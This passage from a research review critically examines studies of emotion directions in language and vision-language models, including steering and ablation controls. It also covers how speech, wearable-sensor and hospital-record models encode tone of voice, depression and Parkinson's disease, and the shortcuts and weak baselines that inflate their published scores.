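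Jeong found no pair of opposite emotions whose vectors had a negative cosine, and suggests that small models may lack the capacity to arrange emotions by pleasantness. A simpler possible explanation is that Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over all emotions. Suppose happy stories average (1, 3), sad stories (−1, 3) and neutral text (0, 0). Subtracting the neutral average leaves vectors with a cosine of 0.8, because both still contain whatever emotional stories have in common. Subtracting the average of the two emotions, (0, 3), leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which have a cosine of −1.

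Stronger steering damaged the models' text in different ways. When Jeong raised the strength from 0.5% to 5% at every layer, the base Llama's output became about 125 times as hard for a separate language model to predict, a sign of incoherence. Gemma 3 repeated words such as "contentment", and Qwen2.5 drifted into Chinese.

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) found the same result in a much larger model, Llama 3 70B. They trained linear probes to separate joy from anger and used the probes' weights as steering directions. The prompt was "Write one sentence." Three people rated 80 sentences from 1 to 10 without knowing how the researchers had steered each one.

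| Steering | Pleasantness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Towards joy | 7.88 | 8.68 |
| Towards joy, by way of neutral | 6.70 | 8.22 |
| Towards anger | 1.07 | 2.47 |
| Towards anger, by way of neutral | 1.08 | 2.40 |

Steering towards anger produced text in which only 46% of the words were recognisable English, and about 40% of those were expletives. Steering through the neutral direction did not make the angry sentences more coherent, although Choi and Weber had hoped it would keep the hidden states in a region the model could handle.

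The raters judged only how pleasant each sentence was, not which emotion it expressed. A string of swear words gets the lowest score whether the direction represents anger, general unpleasantness or swearing. The four conditions also didn't include unsteered sentences or sentences steered in a random direction, so the damage to coherence can't be attributed to anger in particular. The result does show that a direction can separate two emotions well and still work poorly for producing one of them.

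### From text to images

A concept of fear should apply to a frightened face as well as to a frightening story. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, tested whether this holds in three open models that accept text and images. They computed vectors for six emotions from three sets of stories, two collections of real faces, and artificial portraits and scenes.

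Text and image vectors for the same emotion were only modestly similar, with cosines of 0.15 to 0.31. The relations between emotions matched better. Xing and colleagues found the rotation that best aligned the text vectors for five emotions with the image vectors for the same emotions, then applied it to the text vector for the sixth. For three of the four image sources, the rotated vector had a cosine of 0.29 to 0.53 with the image vector for that emotion, and all 27 comparisons exceeded a threshold set by shuffling. For the fourth source, a collection of faces called RAF-DB, only four of nine comparisons exceeded the threshold.

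The text vectors also worked on images without any rotation. When the researchers added an emotion vector while a model processed a face, the model became more likely to name that emotion and less likely to name the others. In Qwen3-VL, vectors from faces raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96, which makes the word about 140 times as likely. Vectors from stories had a similar effect, while random vectors of the same length had almost none. Adding emotion vectors changed the model's judgement of emotion on 47% of faces but its judgement of gender on only 2%. However, the added vectors were very large, at half the length of a typical hidden state.

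Emotion vectors from one model had to be converted before they could be used in another, because two models represent the same emotion with unrelated directions. Xing and colleagues ran 3,000 ordinary photographs through Ministral and Qwen3-VL and found the rotation that best matched the two models' hidden states. They used no emotion vectors or labels to find this rotation, yet Ministral's emotion vectors could steer Qwen3-VL once rotated.

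The arrangement of the six emotions depended more on the source of the stimuli than on the model. With stimuli from RAF-DB, for instance, disgust was closer to happiness. Emotion vectors therefore partly reflect the dataset used to compute them.

Finally, Xing and colleagues removed the space spanned by the six vectors. This harmed emotion recognition much more than removing a random space with the same number of dimensions, but matching the number of dimensions isn't enough to make the control fair.

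### Removing emotion from Qwen

Khan and colleagues used a stricter control to test the removal of emotion directions in Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. They derived directions for eight emotions from 7,417 Reddit comments: joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust. The eight directions sum to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions.

They first reduced each text to eight scores, one for its position along each emotion direction, and trained a probe to predict from these scores whether the text was positive or negative.

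| What the probe used | Tweets, 0.5B | Tweets, 3B | Film reviews, 0.5B | Film reviews, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight emotion scores | 88.66% | 90.70% | 81.88% | 79.13% |
| Seven random dimensions | 53.11% | 54.22% | 63.08% | 62.00% |
| Whole hidden state | 91.70% | 93.46% | 89.11% | 91.28% |

On tweets, eight numbers thus held nearly as much information about sentiment as the whole hidden state. This is unsurprising, because half of the emotions are pleasant and half are unpleasant. The study also has no word-based baseline. On another test of positive and negative tweets, the word-counting classifier in Amin and colleagues' study was right 82.5% of the time.

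Khan and colleagues then removed the emotion space while the models classified 600 tweets. Accuracy fell by 9.33 points in the smaller model and 9.67 in the larger one. Removing seven random dimensions lowered it by only 0.78 and 0.46 points. Judging by these figures alone, the models seem to depend heavily on emotion.

But the emotion space held far more of the hidden state than the random one. Two spaces with the same number of dimensions can hold very different shares of a state. In the state (10, 1), for example, the first number accounts for 99% of the squared length and the second for 1%. A random seven-dimensional space holds on average 7/896, or 0.8%, of the squared length in a model with 896 dimensions, and 0.3% in one with 2,048. The emotion spaces held 4.66% and 8.10% respectively, so removing them took away about 6 and 23 times as much squared length as removing random ones.

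To equalise the disturbance, Khan and colleagues removed only part of the emotion component:

h′ = h − β Q Qᵀ h

The columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the emotion space, so Q Qᵀ h is the part of the hidden state h inside that space. With β = 1, all of it goes. The squared size of the change grows with β², so the two removals match when

β = √(share of squared length in the random space / share in the emotion space)

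Khan and colleagues used a numerical search to find β separately for each text. The average shares above give a β of about 0.41 for the smaller model and 0.21 for the larger.

| Accuracy on 600 tweets | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 87.17% | 87.50% |
| Random space removed | 86.39% | 87.04% |
| Emotion space, matched removal | 84.00% | 85.94% |
| Emotion space, full removal | 77.83% | 77.83% |

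With matched removal, taking out emotion lowered scores by 2.39 and 1.10 points more than taking out random dimensions, or about 14 and 7 of the 600 tweets. Khan and colleagues made eight comparisons across two datasets, so they applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The effects on tweets remained significant, though only narrowly in the larger model (p = 0.042), where a second correction method did not rule out zero effect. The researchers had also inspected these tweets in earlier work.

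On 600 sentences from film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after the correction. A test of this size could easily miss an effect of half a point, so the emotion space may still be relevant to film reviews.

The matched test also removed only about a fifth of the emotion component in the larger model, so it can't show how much the model depends on the whole component. Still, for a disturbance of the same size, removing emotion reduced accuracy three to four times as much as removing random dimensions. A better control for full removal would be to remove a space unrelated to emotion that holds as much of the hidden state as the emotion space does.

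Steering gave clearer results once the researchers removed a single direction that accounted for over 99% of the variation in neutral text. Steering along the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions then moved the models' answers further than any of 50 random directions did, in both models, on both datasets and at every strength. Before the removal, it had moved the answers less than the strongest random direction did.

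The emotion scores added little to what the models already expressed. Khan and colleagues combined the scores with the model's own preference for "positive" or "negative" and tested the combination on 20,000 Amazon reviews. Compared with classifiers that used only the preference, accuracy changed by +1.58, +0.04, +0.52 and −0.30 points in the four settings.

### Distinct emotions, pleasantness or wording?

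Pleasantness can explain nearly all the results of Khan and colleagues' removal test. The emotion space contained between 41% and 67% of the squared length of the direction separating positive from negative text, so removing emotion also removed much of that direction. All eight emotions shifted the answers as their pleasantness would predict. The task allowed only two answers, positive and negative, so a model could answer without distinguishing fear from anger.

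The directions contain more than pleasantness. To choose a layer, Khan and colleagues measured how well the directions separated each of seven emotions, three pleasant and four unpleasant, from the other six. The AUROC averaged 0.88 and 0.90 at the chosen layers. With equal numbers of texts per emotion, a score that registered only whether a text was pleasant would average about 0.79. It would reach 0.75 for each unpleasant emotion, because it would separate that emotion from the three pleasant ones but tie with the other three unpleasant ones, and 0.83 for each pleasant emotion.

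Word choice may account for much of the difference, since grateful people write "thanks" and frightened people write "scared". In Bollepally and colleagues' test, a classifier given only whether a situation was pleasant would have been right 20% of the time. A classifier using word counts was right 54.6% of the time, and one using the hidden states was right 63.6% of the time. Distinct emotions can therefore be recovered, but mostly from information that is easy to get from the words themselves. The emotion categories are also partly a matter of convention. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) warns that the Reddit dataset behind many of these studies reflects one labelling scheme for English comments, not a universal account of emotion.

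Evidence that models use distinct emotions comes mainly from what they write. Wang and colleagues could make a model express any of six emotions, four of them unpleasant, far more reliably than control over pleasantness alone would allow. This doesn't show whether models need such distinctions to understand other people, which matters for a medical chatbot because a frightened patient and a grieving one may sound equally unhappy but need different replies. Researchers could investigate this with Khan and colleagues' method, removing equally large parts of the fear and sadness directions in turn and checking whether the model loses the ability to recognise one emotion while keeping the other.

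## Health and mood in models of speech, body signals and patient records

Speech models take in a person's voice, and other models take in a pulse, the vibrations of a bed or a list of hospital events. When researchers write that one of these models "encodes" depression or Parkinson's disease, they mean the condition of the person in the recording, not a medical fact learned in training. Studies of text could rarely separate such a signal from the wording. But a frightened patient and a grieving one may say the same words in different voices, and with recordings, researchers can keep the words fixed and change only the voice.

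### The same sentences in seven styles

*Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used Expresso, a speech collection in which speakers say the same sentences in different styles. The study included four speakers and seven styles: default, clearly enunciated, happy, sad, confused, laughing and whispered. Because the sentences repeat across styles, a classifier with only the transcript could do little better than the 14.3% accuracy expected from guessing.

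Models that answer questions about a recording usually have three parts. An audio encoder turns the sound into hidden states, a projector converts these into input for a language model, and the language model, or decoder, writes the answer. The researchers studied three such models, Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Chroma (which has some extra stages), and the encoder of Whisper, a speech recogniser. They averaged the hidden states over each recording, then trained linear probes on three of the four speakers at a time and tested them on the fourth.

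| Model | Probe, best encoder layer | Probe, entry to the decoder | Probe, last decoder layer | Style named correctly in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.5% | – | – | – |
| Qwen2-Audio | 82.0% | 78.5% | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85.3% | 81.2% | 73.6% | 53.7% |
| Chroma | 85.3% | 57.2% | 59.5% | 22.6% |

Linear probes can clearly recover style, at least for these four voices. More flexible probes did no better, so the linear ones probably missed little. A measure of overall similarity would not have revealed the differences between styles. In Whisper, hidden states for different styles scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on such a measure, where 1 means the same arrangement, but the probe could still tell the styles apart.

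A probe can read style through to Qwen2-Audio's last layer, yet the model's answers hardly ever name it. Omni, the other Qwen model, gives far better answers even though style is somewhat harder to read by its last layer. How easily a probe can read a property just before the answer is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will state it.

### How the answers were scored

Koduru and colleagues asked each model what the person was saying and told it to describe the tone briefly. They then assigned each reply a tone based on the first keyword in their list that appeared in it. "Cheerful" comes before "laughing" in the list, so a reply describing a cheerful, laughing voice would count as "happy" and be marked wrong for a laughing recording. Like the phrase list in the Medicaid triage study, this scoring probably missed some good answers.

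The list also has no category for enunciated speech. The models were still marked correct on 37% to 52% of those recordings, presumably when they called the tone neutral. If so, a program that always answered "neutral" would be right for two of the seven styles and score 28.6%, more than Qwen2-Audio or Chroma. The 14.3% expected from guessing would then be too low a baseline, and these two models would be even worse at naming speaking style than their scores suggest.

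Omni correctly identified 93.9% of the whispered recordings and 85.1% of the laughing ones, but only 30.4% of the sad ones and 3.8% of the confused ones. Sadness and confusion are the two styles that would matter most to a doctor. When a speaker read a weather forecast sadly, Omni called the tone "sleepy". Sad speech is often slow and low in energy, so the model had apparently detected these qualities but mislabeled them.

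### Words against sound

To measure whether a model's answers followed the words or the voice, Koduru and colleagues defined a leakage ratio:

leakage = N(tone, sentence) / (N(tone, sentence) + N(tone, style))

N is mutual information rescaled to run from 0 to 1. N(tone, sentence) measures how much knowing the sentence helps predict which tone the model will name, and N(tone, style) measures how much knowing the speaker's actual style helps. The ratio is N(tone, sentence) divided by the sum of the two. It is near 1 when the model's answers depend mostly on the words and near 0 when they depend mostly on the sound. For Qwen2-Audio, the two values were 0.2335 and 0.0056, which gives a ratio of 0.977. Chroma's ratio was 0.844 and Omni's was 0.272.

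For example, when the sentence was "Go to hell!", Chroma answered "angry" for all seven styles, including when the speaker whispered or laughed. Qwen2-Audio answered "angry" or "disgusted" for six of the seven. Omni's answer changed with the voice. It answered "sad" for the sad version, "whispering" for the whispered one, and "disgusted" for the confused and laughing ones.

The ratio is biased towards 1 because there are far more sentences than styles. When the researchers grouped the sentences into seven clusters to match the seven styles, the ratios fell to 0.787 for Qwen2-Audio, 0.318 for Chroma and 0.020 for Omni. The models stayed in the same order, but Chroma's ratio fell below 0.5. The researchers class Chroma, like Qwen2-Audio, as driven by content, but this label seems to depend on how one counts sentences.

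All three models gave the same tone in every style for seven sentences with explicit emotion words, such as "I am really, really happy". Koduru and colleagues take this as confirmation that the measure works, but the scoring could also explain it. The prompt asked the models to report what the person said, so a reply might quote the word "happy", and a keyword search of the whole reply would count that as the tone.

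Omni's encoder is nearly identical to Qwen2-Audio's, so the researchers attribute Omni's sensitivity to its training, in which it learned to produce speech as well as text. This is plausible, but comparing one pair of models can't establish the cause. Their projectors also differ, and Chroma doesn't describe speech well even though it produces it too.

Koduru and colleagues tried to fix this by retraining Qwen2-Audio's projector to make style easier to read and content harder to read, but the attempt failed. During training, a classifier on the projector's output came to identify style up to 93.3% of the time, but the retrained model named the right style in only 18.0% of its answers, down from 19.7%. For laughing speech, the figure fell from 17.4% to 0.4%. The researchers conclude that style and content are too entangled for a linear projector to separate. I suspect a simpler explanation,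 which is that the retraining never rewarded good answers, so the decoder didn't learn to use the clearer signal.

Even Omni's sensitivity to sound has limits. One test in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) used emotionally neutral words spoken in an emotional voice. Open models, including Omni, often did worse with both the transcript and the audio than with the audio alone, because the neutral words biased their answers towards "neutral". Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result with both, at 41.7%.

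Adding sound doesn't always improve models' estimates of distress in therapy either. *CBT-Audio* (2026) compares such estimates for patients in recordings of cognitive behavioural therapy. Models given only the transcript underestimated one patient's distress because it left out her hesitation and near-tearful voice. Models given the audio overestimated the distress of another patient, who was calm, while the transcript-only models estimated it correctly.

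### Recognising the speaker instead of the mood

Koduru and colleagues tested their probes on an unseen speaker, which matters because other speech models encode the speaker's identity as well as emotion. In *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) probed 11 models on a collection with 1,327 speakers. The probes identified the speaker with 75% to 99.5% accuracy and the emotion with 88.5% to 94%.

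A probe could get most of its high emotion score by recognising a recording's source, because about 84% of the collection comes from two sources in which every recording is labelled "neutral". Chiu and colleagues also split their training and validation data by recording, so the same voices could be in both. For comparison, they probed five models built only to tell speakers apart, and these scored 84.5% to 93% on emotion. Much of the emotion score may therefore come from recognising the speaker or the source. The researchers acknowledge that the way they split the data and the small test set of 200 recordings limit their results.

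The risk of this shortcut is particularly high in depression research, because one person's recordings usually all have the same label. A model that has learned to recognise a depressed person's voice can label another of their recordings correctly without detecting depression. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) examines this by varying how many of the test speakers also appear in the training data, while keeping the amount of training data constant. In all three architectures tested, models that classified depression well also remained very good at recognising speakers.

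Speech models can also use what people say as a shortcut for detecting depression. According to *DepFlow* (2026), most speech models learn that depressed people in the training data tend to say sadder things, and they become unreliable when the words and the voice don't match. Text alone can provide much of the information needed to detect depression. In *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) found a single direction in Gemma-3-27B that separated depressive from other text with an AUROC of 0.789.

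Small samples make it hard to tell which layers of a speech model carry information about depression. In *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Depression Detection from Speech* (2025), the average F-score ranged from 0.38 to 0.70 depending on the layer, with sharp drops at layers 2, 8 and 18. The paper concludes that no single layer encodes enough about depression, but chance may explain some of the differences between layers. One test in *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (2026) had only five depressed and five healthy speakers, so one person could change the share of depressed speakers detected by 20 percentage points.

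### The interviewer's questions

The best-documented shortcut in this field comes from the interviewer's questions, not the patient's voice. DAIC-WOZ is a widely used set of 189 interviews in which an animated character called Ellie asks people about their lives. A person in another room controls Ellie and chooses from 191 prepared remarks. Many researchers reported that their models detected depression better when given Ellie's questions as well as the participants' answers, supposedly because the questions supplied context.

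Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained models only on what the interviewer, Ellie, said in the transcripts. A network that learns which words indicate depression had an average F-score of 0.88 when trained this way and 0.85 when trained on the participants' answers. When the researchers counted a person as depressed only if both versions of the network did, the score rose to 0.90, the highest published text-based result on the DAIC-WOZ dataset at the time.

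The network's key words clustered in the second half of the interviews, where Ellie asks about past mental health problems. Someone who reports a diagnosis of depression gets follow-up questions such as "do you still go to therapy now". The operator chooses these questions after hearing the person's answer, so the questions themselves reveal it. A second model, based on Longformer, a language model for long documents, scored 0.84 both on all the questions and on the second half alone, but only 0.60 on the first half.

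In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on other interviews and on data held out from model selection. In the Italian ANDROIDS interviews, the interviewers were told to say as little as possible.

| Interviews | Model | Participant's words only | Interviewer's words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, cross-validation | Word network | 0.93 | 0.97 |
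| ANDROIDS, cross-validation | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | Word network | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Word network | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Longformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |

A model that never sees the patient's words should not be able to diagnose almost everyone correctly, as one did on ANDROIDS. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, however, Longformer did better with the participants' words than with Ellie's, and the word network scored 26 points lower than on the development set with either speaker's words. The researchers had chosen the best version of each model on that development set, which had only 35 interviews, and this probably inflated the development scores far more than Ellie's words did. Models do use the interviewer's words as a shortcut, but that is not the only problem with published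 scores on this dataset.

### Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease affects the movements that produce speech, so researchers can test for it with tasks that involve few words or none. In *Exploiting Speech LLM Representations for Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Parkinson's Disease Detection*, Giri, Pang and Kawahara (2026) used recordings of patients and healthy people in Spanish, German and Czech. The speakers held a vowel, repeated syllables quickly or read aloud. No speaker appeared in both the training and the test data.

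The researchers probed four speech models and also asked each one directly whether the speaker had Parkinson's. They scored the probes and the answers on the same scale, the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing gives 0.5. The Medicaid triage study did not use a common scale for the two. The results for Qwen2-Audio are below.

| Test | Probe on encoder | Probe on decoder | Model's answer |
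|---|---|---|---|
| All three languages in training | 0.851 | 0.793 | 0.550 |
| Spanish, after training on German and Czech | 0.719 | 0.680 | 0.558 |
| Czech, after training on German and Spanish | 0.643 | 0.565 | 0.497 |

None of the four models did much better than guessing when asked. Describing up to 17 acoustic measures in the prompt, such as pauses and unsteady pitch, did not help consistently. Giri and colleagues suggest that the signs of disease weaken between the encoder and the language model. In Qwen2.5-Omni, however, the decoder was almost as informative as the encoder when training included all the languages (AUROC 0.874 versus 0.887), yet the model's answers still scored exactly 0.500.

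Omni was also the best of Koduru's models at naming a tone of voice, so it can describe sound in some cases. It may never have learned what Parkinson's sounds like. The probes had hundreds of labelled examples to learn from, while the models had none. The hidden states contain sound features that differ between patients and healthy people, but this doesn't mean the model had linked those features to the disease and didn't report it.

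The table's scores on new languages are too high because the researchers used the test recordings to pick the best layer for each test. When they instead chose the layer using validation data from the training languages, the AUROC of Qwen2-Audio's encoder on Spanish fell from 0.828 to 0.702. With all three languages in training, it hardly changed (0.911 and 0.903). The drop on a new language may come partly from differences between languages and partly from probes that had learned the recording conditions of particular clinics.

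Plantinga, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Box to Biomarker*, studied which sounds a Parkinson's detector relies on. They trained a small classifier on top of Whisper's frozen encoder, using recordings of people in Quebec describing a picture. The test set had 32 people, with equal numbers of patients and controls, men and women, and native French and English speakers, which rules out some easy shortcuts. The best systems had F-scores above 80%, but in a test set this small, one misclassified person changes accuracy by about three percentage points.

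The classifier gave most weight to quiet stretches of the recording, such as pauses, breaths and weak speech. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with only 64 features to split the classifier's internal state into parts they could compare with known acoustic measures. These parts were most strongly linked to spectral flux, which is how much the sound changes from moment to moment and tends to be lower when articulation is flat. In the same people, spectral flux was related to the size of the putamen, a brain region involved in movement.

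That link makes it more believable that the detector responds to the disease. But the acoustic measures alone did not predict Parkinson's well, so they explain only part of what the classifier uses. The classifier may also use language. *Does Language Matter for Early Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech?* (2025), which also uses Quebec recordings, concludes that what people say is an important part of the signal.

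### Apple's pulse and heart models

*Large-Scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (Abbaspourazad, Elachqar and colleagues, December 2023) described two models that Apple had trained on body signals recorded by its watches, with no speech or text. One learned from about 20 million one-minute pulse recordings from 141,207 people, which the watch took in the background by shining light into the skin. The other learned from 3.7 million half-minute electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity that 106,643 people had started themselves by touching the watch.

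Neither model saw any medical labels during this training. The researchers took two recordings from the same person, distorted them slightly, and trained the model to give them similar hidden states while keeping other people's recordings apart. Leaving out a term that spreads the states more evenly, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log( e^(s(own)/τ) / sum of e^(s(other)/τ) )

where s(own) is the cosine similarity between the two recordings of one person, and each s(other) is the similarity to a recording of someone else in the same batch. The constant τ was 0.04, which makes small differences count heavily. If a recording has a similarity of 0.9 with its partner and 0.8 with a stranger's recording, the partner's term is e^2.5, or about 12, times as large.

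This training rewards the model for recognising people. Any trait that stays constant in one person but differs between people can help it do this, including age, sex, a chronic illness or a daily medicine. When the researchers instead paired two distorted copies of one recording, the pulse model's average error in predicting age rose from 3.2 to 6.6 years.

Each model summarises a recording in 256 numbers. Abbaspourazad and colleagues averaged these for each person and trained linear probes to predict answers to a health questionnaire. They compared the results with a baseline that used age, sex, body mass index, ethnicity and heart rate. The table shows AUROCs for some of the 46 questions.

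| Self-reported condition or habit | Pulse model | ECG model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.866 | 0.796 | 0.804 |
| Takes antidepressants | 0.837 | 0.656 | 0.658 |
| Depression | 0.756 | 0.662 | 0.673 |
| Takes beta-blockers | 0.801 | 0.747 | 0.685 |
| Smokes | 0.853 | 0.729 | 0.704 |
| Heart failure | 0.802 | 0.839 | 0.776 |
| Arthritis | 0.785 | 0.746 | 0.782 |
| Cancer | 0.799 | 0.754 | 0.802 |
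| Thyroid disease | 0.760 | 0.728 | 0.769 |

The pulse model reaches an AUROC of 0.799 for cancer using watch data, but a baseline that uses only age, build, heart rate and similar information does just as well. The same is true for arthritis and thyroid disease. For smoking and antidepressant use, the pulse model does much better than the baseline.

The researchers write that their models "encode participants' health information". This seems fair for the pulse model on many conditions, though not all. That model predicted antidepressant use better than it predicted a history of depression, so it may partly detect the medicine's effect on the pulse. The ECG model scored below the baseline on more than half of the questions.

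The pulse model did better than the ECG model, which is surprising because doctors use ECGs to diagnose heart problems. The pulse model had more recordings, but it still did better when the researchers trained it on a similar number, and when they made predictions from single recordings. They suggest that one person's ECGs are so alike that matching them is too easy, so the model learns less from the task. The ECG model was still better for heart failure.

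The comparison with the baseline has a weakness, because a linear probe on the model's 256 numbers can capture complicated effects of age, such as a risk that climbs steeply after 60, while a linear baseline with age as a single number can't. A stricter test would add the 256 numbers to the baseline and measure the improvement, as Tayebi Arasteh did with words and hidden states. The questionnaire also mostly asked whether people had ever had a diagnosis, so some who said yes may have recovered years before.

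### A sensor in the bed

*BCG-FM* (Kjaer, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies Apple's method to a sensor that needs no action from the user. The researchers work for Eight Sleep, which sells beds with a strip under the surface that registers the body's tiny recoil at each heartbeat and breath. They trained their model on about two million hours of recordings from 136,575 people. The recordings in each pair came from different nights up to 90 days apart, and the researchers did not distort them because the nights already differed enough.

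The model estimated the age of healthy adults with an average error of 3.26 years. Across 15 self-reported conditions, its mean AUROC was 0.684, 0.047 higher than that of a baseline using age, sex and body mass index. It beat this baseline for 13 of the 15 conditions. Its scores were highest for diabetes (0.852), high blood pressure (0.810) and sleep apnoea (0.792).

The average gain of 0.047 is modest. The baseline left out heart rate, which made the test easier than Apple's in that respect. A bed sensor measures heart rate directly, so some of the gain may come from that alone. The people in the disease test were also in the unlabelled training data, so the model had already learned to tell them apart, though it had never seen their diagnoses.

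Three outside datasets avoid that second problem but are small. In one with 85 people, the model detected heart failure with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.645 for the baseline. In the same dataset, age, sex and body mass index alone identified atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, with an AUROC of 0.994. The people with this disorder must have differed so much from the others in age or build that a high score from a heart sensor wouldn't show that it can detect the disorder.

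The clearest benefit of this kind of training is a reduced need for labels. With age labels for 500 people, a linear probe on the pretrained model had an error of 4.38 years, about the same as the 4.41 years for a network trained from scratch on all 3,372 labelled people. Medical labels are expensive, so needing fewer of them may matter more in practice than small gains in accuracy.

### Features in a model of hospital records

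The wearable studies looked for conditions that the researchers had named in advance. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, starts without labels. It examines a model trained on sequences of events in electronic health records (EHRs) from MIMIC-IV, the hospital dataset that also supplied the discharge notes for the work on disease directions in language models. Hospitals are considering such models for predicting what will happen to patients, so the researchers wanted to know what this one had learned, not just how well it predicts.

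Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the model's hidden states and had a language model describe each feature. The features were organised by frequency rather than simply reproducing the ICD's disease categories, and some individual features seemed to match whole clinical syndromes.

A syndrome is a set of signs that tend to occur together, and it can involve several of the organ systems on which most ICD chapters are based. Sepsis, an example not taken from the study, can involve fever, low blood pressure and failing kidneys. Features that respond to the whole pattern could add to the ICD by grouping patients according to how events occur together in real patients, which a list of separate codes does not do.

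The researchers compared the features' activity with ICD-based disease labels they had set aside, and the two agreed. They also used activation patching to test whether simpler features in earlier layers feed into the syndrome features, and found that changing the earlier features measurably affected the later ones. This second check goes further than most of the speech and wearable studies, which only read hidden states. It supports the claim that the model uses some features to build others, but not necessarily that its predictions for patients depend on the syndrome features.

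The researchers call the syndromes "candidate matches", which is sensibly cautious. A language model wrote the descriptions, and such labels can be badly wrong. For example, a feature labelled "vehicle maintenance" responded to heart-valve replacements. Features may also change from one training run to the next. A syndrome feature that reappeared in several runs and in records from another hospital would be a much better candidate for a real clinical grouping.
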